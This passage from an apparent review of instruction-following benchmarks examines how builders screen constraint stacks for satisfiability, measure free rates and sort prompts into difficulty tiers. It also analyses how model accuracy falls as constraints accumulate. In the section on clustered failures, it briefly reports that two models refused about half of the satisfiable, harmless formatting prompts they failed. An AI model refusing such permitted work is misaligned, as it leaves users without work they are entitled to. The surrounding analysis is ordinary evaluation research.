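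Rules exclude only the conflicts that the builders thought of. Vasileva lists nine pairs of constraints that are always incompatible, but omits at least one. If one constraint requires each sentence to be longer (or shorter) than the one before, and another requires the sentence lengths to read the same forwards and backwards, the first and last sentences must have both different and equal lengths. If the code follows the published list, a random draw could include this pair. The paper's compatibility appendix also treats constraint F1 as a demand for JSON, while its list of constraints defines F1 as a Markdown table, so it is unclear which pairs the program actually blocks.

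The rules also change the mix of constraints, because types that conflict with many others become rare in large stacks. Vasileva tried to limit this when choosing the types. For example, she loosened a candidate that required sentence lengths to follow the Fibonacci sequence, because it would have fixed the number, lengths and order of the sentences. She also checked how hard the surviving constraints were on their own, and found no significant difference in average difficulty between small and large stacks. That is reassuring, but constraints with the same average difficulty can still test different skills.

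### IFHardBench and its witnesses

MERA's IFHardBench, the Russian benchmark described earlier, includes a witness for every prompt. It has 1,260 prompts and 61 types of constraint in five families: counting, wording, style, format and conditional rules. Each prompt combines three to six constraints, averaging 4.43, from at least two families. The prompts use only 81 different writing tasks, on nine everyday topics. The tasks are trivial, such as describing a place where the writer can relax, so that a model never fails for lack of knowledge.

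More than half of the prompts (717) also contain a paragraph of background. In some, this paragraph is a decoy that describes a formatting habit different from what the constraints require. Forty templates vary the tone of the opening and closing lines, from a polite request to a strict order. MERA (2026) released the benchmark on September 1, 2026 and keeps the test prompts private so that developers cannot train on them.

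A program builds each witness from a bank of sentences written by people. It selects sentences and may reorder them, break lines, switch to lowercase, put a word in bold, or add the task line or a count, but it never invents text. It runs the benchmark's own checkers on each witness and discards any prompt for which it cannot build one.

One prompt asks what the writer does in their free time purely for pleasure. The answer must be exactly 492 characters long, have four paragraphs of three sentences each, and avoid the letter "п". The last word of the first paragraph must also appear in the last paragraph. The witness meets all these constraints, using "время" (time) as the repeated word, but its last paragraph is disjointed. It calls an evening's work the best time of the day, then says that the road took exactly twenty minutes, and then that the writer is online less and less.

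So a witness proves that some text can pass all the checkers, but not that a sensible answer to the request can. A skilled writer could probably produce a sensible answer that passes for this prompt, but the example shows why a person should also review the prompts, and MERA still plans to have people review at least 100 of them. If a checker wrongly accepted a witness, an impossible stack would also go unnoticed.

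This method favours constraints that a program can meet by choosing and arranging existing sentences. The program is less likely to find a witness for a constraint that needs special wording in every sentence. To counter this, MERA sets quotas for the mix of constraints and adds extra prompts for the rarer types. Even so, constraints that fix the shape of the whole answer, such as a JSON object or a table, can be combined with few others and make up only 210 of the 5,585 constraints in the benchmark. IFHardBench is therefore of fairly little use to a developer who mainly wants to know whether a model can produce JSON.

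#### Constraints that models meet by accident

A stack can be satisfiable and still be a poor test. The lift note must contain "lift" and "Monday", but almost any sensible note about a lift closing on Monday would contain both. A constraint's *free rate* is how often answers meet it when the prompt doesn't ask for it, and for these two words it is close to 1. Requiring "motor" instead would lower the free rate, and the witness above would still pass.

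Free rates matter most when a stack consists mainly of easy constraints. If five independent constraints each have a free rate of 0.9, a model that ignored all five would still pass all of them 59% of the time. If each free rate were 0.125, the model would do so about three times in 100,000.

MERA measured free rates on 162 unconstrained answers to its own writing tasks and set a limit of 0.15. The highest rate among the constraints it kept was 0.125. The margin of error at this sample size is about five percentage points, so the true rate for some constraints could be slightly above the limit.

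Conditional constraints, such as one that depends on whether the background mentions rain, are harder to deal with. MERA measured the two branches separately because an average could hide the fact that one is easy. When the condition is false, the constraint forbids a word that is unlikely to appear anyway, so a model can pass without reading the rule. MERA acknowledges this and treats the false cases as controls. The condition is true in 69% of cases, so close to a third of the conditional constraints add little difficulty.

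The limit also removes some constraints that people use. A ban on a particular word or on digits may have a high free rate, but a company that bans a competitor's name from its chatbot's answers still needs to know whether the ban works. To test such a constraint properly, the builders need a task that makes a violation likely, such as a question about that competitor.

#### One or two hard constraints per prompt

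MERA combines one or two hard constraints with clear, easy ones in each stack. A stack of moderately hard constraints could produce about the same score. Suppose a model meets each constraint independently. If it meets one constraint 50% of the time and each of four others 98% of the time, it passes 0.50 × 0.98⁴ = 46% of prompts. If it meets each of the five 86% of the time, it passes 0.86⁵ = 47%.

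MERA prefers the uneven stack because difficulty often comes from vague wording, which is more likely with five moderately hard constraints than with one hard constraint. Failures are also easier to explain, since most of them involve the same constraint. But the score depends heavily on a few skills. A model trained to count characters exactly could score much higher on prompts like the one with 492 characters without getting better at handling several constraints at once.

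### Keeping what a strong model can solve

Xu and colleagues used a strong model to test whether the tasks in ComplexIF could be satisfied. They first marked six types of constraint that leave no room for others, such as "answer only with a, b, c or d", and never combined them with another constraint. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote up to eight final answers to each task. The researchers kept a task if at least one answer met every constraint.

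A successful answer shows that the stack can be satisfied, so this filter gives the same guarantee as MERA's method, again provided the checkers are correct. The answer is also more likely to make sense, because a model wrote it in response to the actual request.

The filter cannot tell an impossible task from one that is merely too hard for the model, and it removes both. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, it keeps a task with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. Suppose it meets each constraint 40% of the time, independently of the others:

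| Constraints in the task | Success on one try | Chance of keeping the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 98% |
| 2 | 16% | 75% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 41% |

If the builders started with equal numbers of tasks with one, two and three constraints, single-constraint tasks would make up 46% of the tasks left after filtering and three-constraint tasks 19%. The filter removes a larger share of hard tasks than easy ones, and the hard tasks it keeps are the ones that suit the model.

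The real pool was even more uneven. About 65% of the tasks that survived the filter and some further exclusions had only one constraint, and some constraint types appeared in 113 tasks while others appeared in just one. Xu and colleagues then capped each type at 50 tasks, favoring tasks with more constraints. This cut the pool from 2,146 tasks to 1,245 and lowered the share with a single constraint to 46%. Rebalancing could not restore tasks the filter had removed, so a type with one surviving task still had only one.

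Of the final tasks, 1,010 came from GPT-5.4 and 235 from Claude Opus 4.6. Almost every tested model found the Opus tasks easier, by up to 12 points, so two teams that follow the same procedure with different models could get tests of different difficulty.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong | Constraints it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility rules | No conflict of a listed kind | Conflicts that nobody listed | Those that clash with few others |
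| Witness built from a sentence bank | Some text passes every checker | The text may not make sense | Those that ready-made sentences can meet |
| Success in eight tries | Some text passes every checker | The model may have been lucky | Those that the model already handles well |

Using several safeguards together makes sense because they catch different mistakes. Rules are quick to apply and can discard most impossible draws before anyone looks for a witness. Looking for a witness can then reveal a conflict that the rules missed.

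### Sorting the prompts into tiers

Once the prompts are satisfiable, the builders have to sort them into easy and hard tiers. The simplest way is to count some feature of each prompt before running any models. Vasileva counts constraints, from 1 to 12. Mao and Chen count the levels of nested sections each prompt asks for, and have 150 prompts at each of four depths. These tiers do not depend on any model, so they stay the same as models improve.

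However, prompts with the same number of constraints can differ greatly in difficulty. Both repairs of the lift note give five constraints, but one leaves four spare words and the other leaves none. The size of the tiers can also mislead. Mao and Chen examined 606 real prompts that set a format, taken from applications on GitHub. About 32% had no nesting, and only 4% were three or more levels deep. Their benchmark splits its prompts equally among four depths, so its overall average weights deep nesting far more heavily than real use would. Separate scores for each depth are more informative than that average.

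Builders can also sort instructions into tiers by their own judgement. InFoBench, a 2024 benchmark, has easy and hard sets chosen this way. It breaks each instruction into yes-or-no requirements, and a language model judges whether a response meets them. Vasileva reports that GPT-4 met about 89% of the requirements overall and that no model met all of those about numbers or language. Builders who use judgement can consider things that a count of constraints misses, such as an unfamiliar subject or an awkward combination. But a gap in scores between the sets could then come from harder subjects as much as from harder constraints, and a model judge's errors could add to it.

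People are also not very good at guessing what is hard for models. In ComplexIF, models met 52% of constraints about ratios, such as two statements for every question, but only 24% of those about repeating text, which many people would have expected to be easier.

MERA ranks the 1,260 prompts in IFHardBench by predicted difficulty and divides them into four tiers of 315, called easy, medium, hard and expert. It does not explain how it predicts difficulty. One possible method is to multiply the pass rates that a prompt's constraints had in earlier tests, as in the independence prediction. Predicting difficulty lets builders place a new prompt in a tier without first running models on it.

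But quartiles only rank prompts against each other, so an "expert" tier could still be easy for current models. One can test the prediction by checking whether scores fall from one tier to the next. MERA has evaluated several current models and put the results on its leaderboard, according to its launch announcement, but neither the announcement nor the benchmark's description gives scores for the four tiers. Small differences between tiers would be inconclusive anyway, because with 315 prompts per tier and scores near 50%, two neighbouring tiers could differ by almost eight points by chance.

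The remaining method is to run models on the prompts and sort the prompts by how often the models pass. This avoids guessing which prompts are hard for models, but it is circular, because if the hard tier consists of prompts that models failed, those same results are guaranteed to show a low score on it. Suppose a model has exactly a 60% chance of passing each of 1,000 equally hard prompts. It might pass 600 and fail 400 by chance. If the builders called the 600 easy and the 400 hard, the model would score 100% on the easy tier and 0% on the hard one. On a second run, it would score about 60% on both.

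Averaging over many models and answers reduces the role of luck, but not the circularity. Vasileva, for example, divided prompts into thirds by how often models met the constraints. Among prompts with one constraint, models passed 94% of the easiest third and 44% of the hardest. Only the size of that gap is informative, since the sorting had already determined its direction. A fairer approach is to sort the prompts using one group of models and report scores for another. Even then, the hard tier may be unfair to models that resemble the first group, because that group's weaknesses determined which prompts counted as hard.

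Vasileva also used pass rates to choose constraints, which is less circular than using them to define tiers. She tested each type of constraint on its own with three models and adjusted its settings, aiming for a pass rate between 20% and 80%. She dropped one that required short and long words to alternate, because the models never satisfied any of the three versions she tried. The tiers still depended only on the number of constraints.

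Pass rates also don't show differences among prompts that every model fails. Of the 1,168 ComplexIF tasks that Xu and colleagues analysed for difficulty, 421 were solved by none of the 14 models and only 46 by all of them. Pass rates alone can't distinguish those 421 tasks from impossible ones, and the main evidence that they are hard but solvable is that a model solved each of them once when the benchmark was built.

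## Hard tiers made by adding constraints

Adding constraints to a prompt is the most direct way to build a harder tier. The writing task can stay the same, so that any fall in the score comes from the added constraints. A longer list gives the model more chances to fail, may make each constraint harder to meet, and may include constraints that conflict. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured these effects in detail, and their authors disagree about how much constraints interfere with each other.

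### From five constraints to thousands

*FollowBench* (2023) starts with a plain instruction and adds one constraint at a time, up to five. The constraints in each series belong to one category, such as style or format, and the level at which a model starts to fail is an estimate of its limit. Quality fell between the first and fifth levels for almost all of the 13 models tested, according to the review of earlier work in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026). FollowBench relies on a model judge for many verdicts, and since such judges become more lenient as constraints are added, quality may have fallen further than the scores show.

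*Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses only checkers to score responses. Its dataset, VFF, adds one, two or three constraints (levels 1 to 3) from a pool of about 60 to everyday requests, with 7,000 test prompts at each level. The last column below shows the predicted score for three constraints if meeting each one is independent of meeting the others, which is the level-1 score cubed.

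| Model | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) | Predicted level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 65.6 | 40.0 | 23.6 | 28.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 60.4 | 31.9 | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B after training on VFF | 85.6 | 59.7 | 38.4 | 62.6 |

The prediction accounts for most of the 70B model's fall. The trained 8B model falls much further than predicted, so its training seems to have helped more with single constraints than with combinations. Some random combinations may also be impossible to satisfy. Wang and colleagues checked each prompt by hand, but the clashes they describe are between a constraint and the request, such as a ten-word limit on a long story.

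*RECAST* (2025) has a test set of 500 tasks, each with at least 15 constraints available, and four difficulty tiers. The easiest tier uses five constraints per task, which is the maximum in FollowBench. The harder tiers add more constraints to the same tasks, so differences in subject cannot explain differences in score between tiers. According to Kutomanov's review, the paper was motivated by the observation that models stop coping beyond about ten explicit requirements, and its main result is that training on heavily constrained examples helps. Vasileva points out that four tier scores are too few to show the shape of the decline.

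IFScale, a 2025 benchmark from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, adds many more constraints, all of the same type. Models must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words. When given 500 words to include, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Some reasoning models stayed close to perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while other models declined steadily or lost most of their accuracy early on.

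Those results are out of date. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, reran the test in 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models gave much the same curves as before, but newer models included all 500 words, and Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 left out about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 dipped once, at 4,000, but included 99% at 5,000, although Arize made only 92 calls to it.

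These are constraint-level scores. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks 50, so it would fail a test that required every word. Including a word is also one of the easiest constraints to stack, because the model can put the word almost anywhere and it seldom makes the next word harder to include.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mixes different types of constraints. Its benchmark, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts for business texts such as marketing emails, each with 1 to 20 constraints from a pool of 21. Scores for the seven models tested did not decline smoothly as constraints were added. Qwen3 8B did best with up to about six constraints, scores fluctuated when there were 7 to 15, and nearly every model dropped beyond 15. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, while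 Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better with later ones.

MOSAIC's largest stacks are less demanding than their size suggests. A model judge scores eight of the 21 constraints, and the tested models meet several of these, such as avoiding contradictions, almost every time and would probably do so without being asked. The stacks of 20 are also nearly identical, since each leaves out only one constraint, so the drop beyond 15 constraints may partly reflect which constraints always appear together.

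The number of constraints is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the types are comparably difficult. Harada and colleagues tested GPT-4o on each of ManyIFEval's 15 types separately. It always avoided commas when told to, but met one kind of character-count constraint only 62% of the time. Multiplying the rates for its five weakest types predicts a prompt-level accuracy of 28%. The same calculation for five of its strongest types (a title, quotation marks, no commas, required words and all capitals) predicts 95%. A test that only counts constraints would put both sets in the same tier.

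### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation (August 2026) gives the most detailed account of how scores change with *k*. It tests 15 models on prompts that combine 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. A typical prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", using only words of up to eight letters and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

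The test has 4,527 prompts. Vasileva made 444 of them impossible on purpose, to see which constraints models give up, and left those out of the results below. The other 4,083 give two very different curves. Constraint-level accuracy, averaged over the models, falls slowly:

constraint-level accuracy ≈ 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each added constraint multiplies the average pass rate by 0.922, a loss of about 8%. Vasileva fitted this curve to stacks of up to eight, and it then predicted the results for 9 to 12 to within 0.2 points on average. Prompt-level accuracy falls much faster:

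prompt-level accuracy ≈ e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.003

| *k* | Constraint-level, fitted (%) | Prompt-level, fitted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 69.0 |
| 4 | 56.4 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 40.8 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 29.5 | 1.4 |

The measured values at *k* = 8 were 40.7% and 5.7%. The fitted curve loses about 31% of its remaining height with each added constraint, so it shows no sudden change, although Vasileva calls the collapse a phase transition.

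Accuracy varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. The table gives constraint-level accuracy for seven of the 15 models, and the smallest number of stacked constraints at which each model's prompt-level accuracy drops below 50%.

| Model | *k* = 1 (%) | *k* = 4 (%) | *k* = 8 (%) | *k* = 12 (%) | Below 50% of prompts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 7 |
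| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3 | 73.3 | 50.2 | 23.5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 11.8 | 1 |

In Vasileva's results, 12 of the 15 models fall below 50% at three constraints or fewer. Her conclusion that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints describes only the best two models. Scores on single constraints also poorly predict scores on many constraints at once. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Llama 3.1 405B by 28 points with one constraint but trails it by 19 points at the largest number tested.

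Some of these differences reflect the limit on how much text a model may produce, including its reasoning, rather than how well it follows instructions. Vasileva let Claude 4.7 Opus write up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) and the other models 4,096. With the 4,096-token limit, Claude ranked tenth instead of second. DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three constraints to five when she raised its limit.

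GPT-5.5's results again show how much the type of constraint matters. The model included 99% of 5,000 keywords in Arize's test, but met only 83.8% of the constraints when Vasileva's test combined seven of them.

### Number of constraints or kind of constraint

A larger stack might score lower because it happens to contain harder constraints. To rule this out, Vasileva checked that the constraints in large stacks were no harder on average, and drew the numbers inside them, such as word counts, from the same ranges at every *k*. She also shuffled the order of the constraints in every prompt. Position had almost no effect on whether models met a constraint, unlike in MOSAIC, but her analysis combines all the models and could hide opposite effects in different models.

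Vasileva's last control compares the easy, medium and hard thirds of the prompts at each *k*. With one constraint, the easy and hard thirds are 50 points apart, but the thirds converge as constraints are added. She says in one place that they meet at five or six constraints and in another that they meet at 9 to 12. The later range fits her data better, because she reports that they meet at about 1.5% accuracy, and average prompt-level accuracy is still above 10% at *k* = 6.

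Multiplication alone would make the thirds converge, so the convergence does not support her conclusion that initial difficulty no longer matters in large stacks. Suppose that models meet easy constraints 80% of the time and hard ones 60% of the time, independently. The gap is 20 points for one constraint. With 12 constraints, models meet the whole easy stack 6.9% of the time and the whole hard stack 0.2% of the time. The gap is then under 7 points, but models are still about 30 times as likely to succeed on the easy stack. The thirds converge because all the scores approach zero, and the type of constraint may matter as much as before.

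Her results by constraint type are consistent with this. Accuracy falls from its starting level about twice as fast for constraints on structure and order as for constraints on particular words and letters. The table compares each constraint's pass rate when used alone with its average pass rate over all stack sizes.

| Constraint | Alone (%) | All stack sizes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86 | 30 |
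| Exact number of paragraphs | 100 | 40 |
| First letters of the sentences spell a word | 99 | 50 |
| Exact number of sentences | 100 | 54 |
| Include certain words | 98 | 80 |
| Use no digits | 99 | 83 |
| Avoid a certain word | 98 | 90 |

Vasileva's explanation is that a model must track some constraints throughout the answer but can meet others with a single decision. To test this, she also gave partial credit for near misses. Compliance tends to fall faster for constraints with many near misses, where models seem to understand the request but fail to carry it out (a correlation of −0.58 with the slope of the decline).

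The ban on a letter is an awkward exception. A model has to observe it in every word, yet its pass rate in stacks of eight or more constraints is still 95% of its single-constraint rate. The pass rate for the ban on a word also stays high, probably because most answers would not have contained the word anyway.

### Are failures independent?

Vasileva argues that large stacks of constraints fail because small, nearly independent failures accumulate, rather than because the constraints interfere with each other. Her main evidence is the correlation φ (phi), which measures whether two constraints in the same stack tend to fail together. It is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Across 601 pairs, φ averaged 0.067, and 54% of pairs were within 0.05 of zero.

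The highest values, around 0.5, are for pairs of constraints that depend on the same feature of the answer. If the first letters of the sentences must spell DREAM and the answer must have five sentences, an answer with six sentences fails both constraints. Vasileva regards this as a mechanical link rather than interference, which seems right.

However, the totals are inconsistent with independent failures. If every model met each constraint 40.7% of the time at *k* = 8, and failures were independent, only 0.407⁸ ≈ 0.08% of answers would meet all eight. The measured figure is 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

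Part of the discrepancy comes from averaging over unequal models. GPT-5.5's rate at *k* = 8 is 80.2%, which gives a predicted accuracy of 17%, while the predictions for the weakest models are close to zero. Averaging the separate predictions for all 15 models gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that. The measured accuracy is still almost four times this corrected prediction.

The thresholds can be used to compare a single model's results at different numbers of constraints. GPT-5.5's pass rate first drops below 50% at seven constraints, so it must have passed at least 50% of prompts with six.

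| Model | *k* | Constraint-level accuracy (%) | Independence prediction (%) | Measured prompt-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 85.8 | 40 | At least 50% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 5 | 80.2 | 33 | At least 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 71.7 | 37 | At least 50% |

All three beat the prediction by at least 10 points, so their failures cluster in certain prompts. Differences in difficulty between constraint types would not cause this clustering if constraints were stacked purely at random, because chance would spread the hard types across the prompts. Something must make many constraints in the same answer pass or fail together.

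Refusals are one likely cause, because a refusal violates most of the constraints in a stack at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed. Answer extraction is another likely cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required tags only 47% of the time, and otherwise the checkers judged its whole response, including any reasoning. The compatibility rules may also group easy constraints together, since they determine which combinations are kept.

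A φ of 0.067 is compatible with this much clustering because small correlations add up across the 28 pairs in a stack of eight constraints. If each constraint is met 40.7% of the time and every pair has that correlation, the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of clustered results, predicts that all eight will be met 0.5% of the time. This is six times the prediction for independent failures.

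Vasileva makes her own comparison between measured accuracy and the accuracy predicted if constraints were independent. Models beat the prediction by 26.4 points at *k* = 1 and by 1.0 point at *k* = 12. The gap at *k* = 1 cannot come from combining constraints, since there is only one. It probably arises because she bases her predictions on each constraint's average pass rate over all stack sizes, which is far below its pass rate alone. The gap at *k* = 12 is large in relative terms, because measured accuracy is only 1.4%, more than three times her prediction of about 0.4%.

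Accumulation also leaves out the fall in constraint-level accuracy. If adding constraints only gave models more chances to fail, each constraint would pass as often in a stack of 12 as on its own. Instead, the average rate falls from about 72% to 29%. The size of this effect is clear from the predictions for *k* = 8:

| Assumption, with independent failures | Prompt-level accuracy at *k* = 8 |
|---|---|
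| Each model keeps its single-constraint rate | 15% |
| Each model has its actual rate at *k* = 8 | 1.5% |
| Measured result | 5.7% |

Accumulation alone would lower the average pass rate from 71% to 15%. The lower pass rates on stacked constraints would reduce it further to 1.5%, but clustering raises it to 5.7%. Accumulation matters much less for GPT-5.5, the strongest model. At its single-constraint pass rate of 98.4%, it would pass 89% of prompts with seven constraints, but it passes fewer than half. Most of its decline comes from constraints becoming harder to meet when combined.

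### Stacks that nobody screened

Anand and Chattaraj's account centres on interference. Their benchmark draws stacks of 1 to 20 constraints from a set of 22, each with a checker. Examples include valid JSON, at most 50 words, and a section headed "Assumptions". They tested three models on 30 random stacks of each size, pairing each stack with ten requests for advice. The table shows the follow rate, their name for constraint-level accuracy.

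| Model | 1 constraint (%) | 5 (%) | 16 (%) | 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4 | 82.7 | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9 | 82.3 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4 | 84.5 | 25.9 | 20.0 |

The ranking of the models depends on the task. On programming problems with 20 constraints, GPT-5-mini scored 44%, about the same as Sonnet and ten percentage points above Gemini.

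Anand and Chattaraj did not remove impossible stacks, because real prompts can contain contradictions too. They list 15 pairs, out of 231, that no answer can satisfy. Nine of them combine JSON with something that cannot appear in a JSON answer, such as a bulleted list. In a random stack of *k* constraints, the expected number of impossible pairs is:

expected impossible pairs = (15/231) × *k*(*k* − 1)/2

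| *k* | Pairs in the stack | Expected impossible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 28 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 66 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 120 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 190 | 12.3 |

Each impossible pair forces at most one additional failure, so at *k* = 5 these pairs can lower the follow rate by up to 0.65/5 = 13 points. Even a model that always violates as few constraints as possible would lose about 8 points. The three models' follow rates fell by 12 to 14 points between one constraint and five, so contradictions in the prompts could explain most of the early decline.

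At *k* = 20, the same bound would be 62 points, but this is far too high because the pairs overlap. A model can resolve all 15 pairs by dropping four constraints: JSON, all lowercase, the code fence around the answer, and one of two incompatible length limits. If it followed all the others, it would score about 82% on average. A model that always chose JSON would instead violate up to nine other constraints and score about 58%.

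Sonnet's 60% lies between these two figures, so impossible pairs could in principle explain its whole decline. They cannot explain all of Gemini's decline, and GPT-5-mini scores 38 points below even the model that always chooses JSON. Prompt-level accuracy would be useless here, because any 20 of the 22 constraints include a contradiction and every model would score zero.

#### Which pairs interfere

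Anand and Chattaraj also tested every pair by itself, using the interaction score described earlier. They count a pair as a conflict if its score is significantly below zero, and they separate impossible pairs from those a model could have satisfied.

| Model | Satisfiable pairs in conflict | Share of the 216 satisfiable pairs (%) | Impossible pairs in conflict | Pairs that did better than predicted |
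|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 12.0 | 15 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34 | 15.7 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 10.6 | 13 | 27 |

When given only one constraint, Sonnet ended with a summary line every time and gave a confidence score in the required form 95% of the time. When a prompt asked for both, it never did both, although an answer could easily give the score first and the summary last. Other constraints were easier to meet together. For example, Sonnet was more likely to name its sources when the prompt also required a section where they would fit.

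The main figure for conflicts contains a mistake. Anand and Chattaraj report that about 12% of satisfiable pairs interfere, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. The 12% matches Sonnet's share in the table but lies outside the reported interval. Treating the pairs as independent gives an interval of about 8% to 16%. The printed interval is centred on 8%, or about 17 pairs, so it may come from a different rule for deciding which conflicts are significant. Anand and Chattaraj say the count is sensitive to that rule.

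They put more weight on the pattern of conflicts than on the number of conflicts, because the pattern is similar across models. The correlations between models are modest, at 0.23 to 0.28, and they include the impossible pairs, which every model must fail, so agreement on the satisfiable pairs alone may be weaker. The published rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 answers per pair, too few to detect mild interference.

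GPT-5-mini has the fewest conflicts but the steepest decline, with its follow rate dropping to 20%. Constraints therefore became much harder for it to meet in large stacks, in a way that tests of two constraints at a time do not capture. Anand and Chattaraj attribute the decline to accumulation, but accumulation can lower only prompt-level accuracy, not the follow rate. If GPT-5-mini met each constraint 96% of the time regardless of the others, its follow rate would be 96% at every stack size.

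### Two meanings of interference

The two studies measure different things, so their results need not conflict. Suppose a model always meets constraint A or B when it is the only one in the prompt. When a prompt asks for both, the model meets each one half the time, independently, and so meets both 25% of the time. Anand and Chattaraj would record strong interference, because 25% is far below the 100% expected from the single-constraint rates. Vasileva would record no interference, because failures on A and B are unrelated when both are in the prompt, which makes φ zero.

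| | Vasileva | Anand and Chattaraj |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory pairs | Screened out by rules | Left in, then counted separately |
| Where pairs appear | Inside stacks of four or more | By themselves |
| Meaning of interference | Failures of two constraints are linked | Two constraints do worse together than their single rates predict |
| Finding | Average φ of 0.067 | 23 to 34 satisfiable pairs in conflict, depending on the model |
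| What the method misses | Constraints that lower each other's pass rates | Effects that need three or more constraints |

Vasileva's φ cannot detect a complete conflict, where a model always keeps one constraint and always breaks the other. Neither result varies, so there is no correlation to measure. Her result therefore does not rule out the conflicts that Anand and Chattaraj found, but it counts against the idea that the collapse happens because certain pairs of constraints fail together.

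Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, are closer to Anand and Chattaraj's position. They tested stacks of up to ten instructions and found that growing tension between instructions is an important reason performance declines. Their tool scores conflict by degree, so two instructions can partly conflict without being incompatible. In MOSAIC, for example, most models were worse at keeping a text easy to read when they also had to use given keywords, probably because some of those keywords are long or technical.

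This kind of tension would help explain why pass rates fall even in Vasileva's screened stacks. Her rules remove combinations of constraints that no answer can satisfy, but keep those that only a few answers can. A constraint on sentence length can be easy to meet by itself but hard when the answer must also have a fixed word count and start each sentence with a certain letter.

Kutomanov tested whether scores would still fall without tension between constraints. Each rule required replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, so no rule could make another harder to satisfy. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, still made more mistakes as the number of rules grew. It could handle about 37 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, and about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. Tension is therefore not necessary for a decline, at least in this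 model. But most of Vasileva's models began to fail at only a handful of constraints, far fewer than 37, which suggests that the number of constraints alone accounts for little of the difficulty in her stacks.

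## Hard tiers made from unfamiliar constraints and reworded prompts

A prompt with one constraint can be as hard as a prompt with several if models have had little training on that kind of constraint. In 2025, models that passed 85% to 91% of IFEval's prompts failed most of IFBench's prompts, which rarely have more than one constraint. Another benchmark, IFEval++, keeps IFEval's constraint types but has ten versions of each prompt, and a model succeeds only if its answers to all ten pass.

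### The 58 new types in IFBench

Pyatkin and colleagues collected some ideas for constraints from people who use language models, and wrote others themselves to cover skills such as counting and copying. They kept only constraints that a short Python program could check. The 58 types fall into seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Count | Mention at least N different people by name |
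| Ratio | Write three sentences with equal numbers of characters and no words in common |
| Words | Use only words whose length is a prime number |
| Sentence | Make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the one before |
| Format | Nest brackets at least five levels deep |
| Copy | Copy the words between two given positions in the request |
| Custom | Count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7 |

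Most prompts attach a constraint to a real request from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Pyatkin and colleagues chose requests that are not in WildChat's public release, so that models could not have trained on them, and had people check that each constraint suited its request. The custom constraints are complete prompts, and some also test knowledge, such as listing the European capitals north of 45 degrees in order of latitude.

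*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) counts 256 IFBench prompts with one constraint and 44 with two. That is an average of 1.15 constraints per prompt, compared with 1.54 in IFEval. The table gives the same models' scores on both benchmarks, taken from the leaderboard that Pyatkin and colleagues keep with their code. The IFBench scores are generally prompt-level accuracy under loose scoring.

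| Model | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 95.0 | 69.3 | 25.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91.3 | 42.3 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.3 | 35.0 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.1 | 38.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 85.6 | 37.3 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 52.3 | 13.1 |

Gemini's IFEval score is 20 points below that of the much smaller Qwen3 8B, which suggests a fault in how the answers were collected or scored. The number of constraints can't explain why the other models score lower on IFBench than on IFEval, because IFBench has fewer per prompt. If failures are independent, Claude 4 Sonnet's scores imply that it met each constraint about 94% of the time on IFEval and 46% on IFBench.

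### Overfitted models or harder constraints

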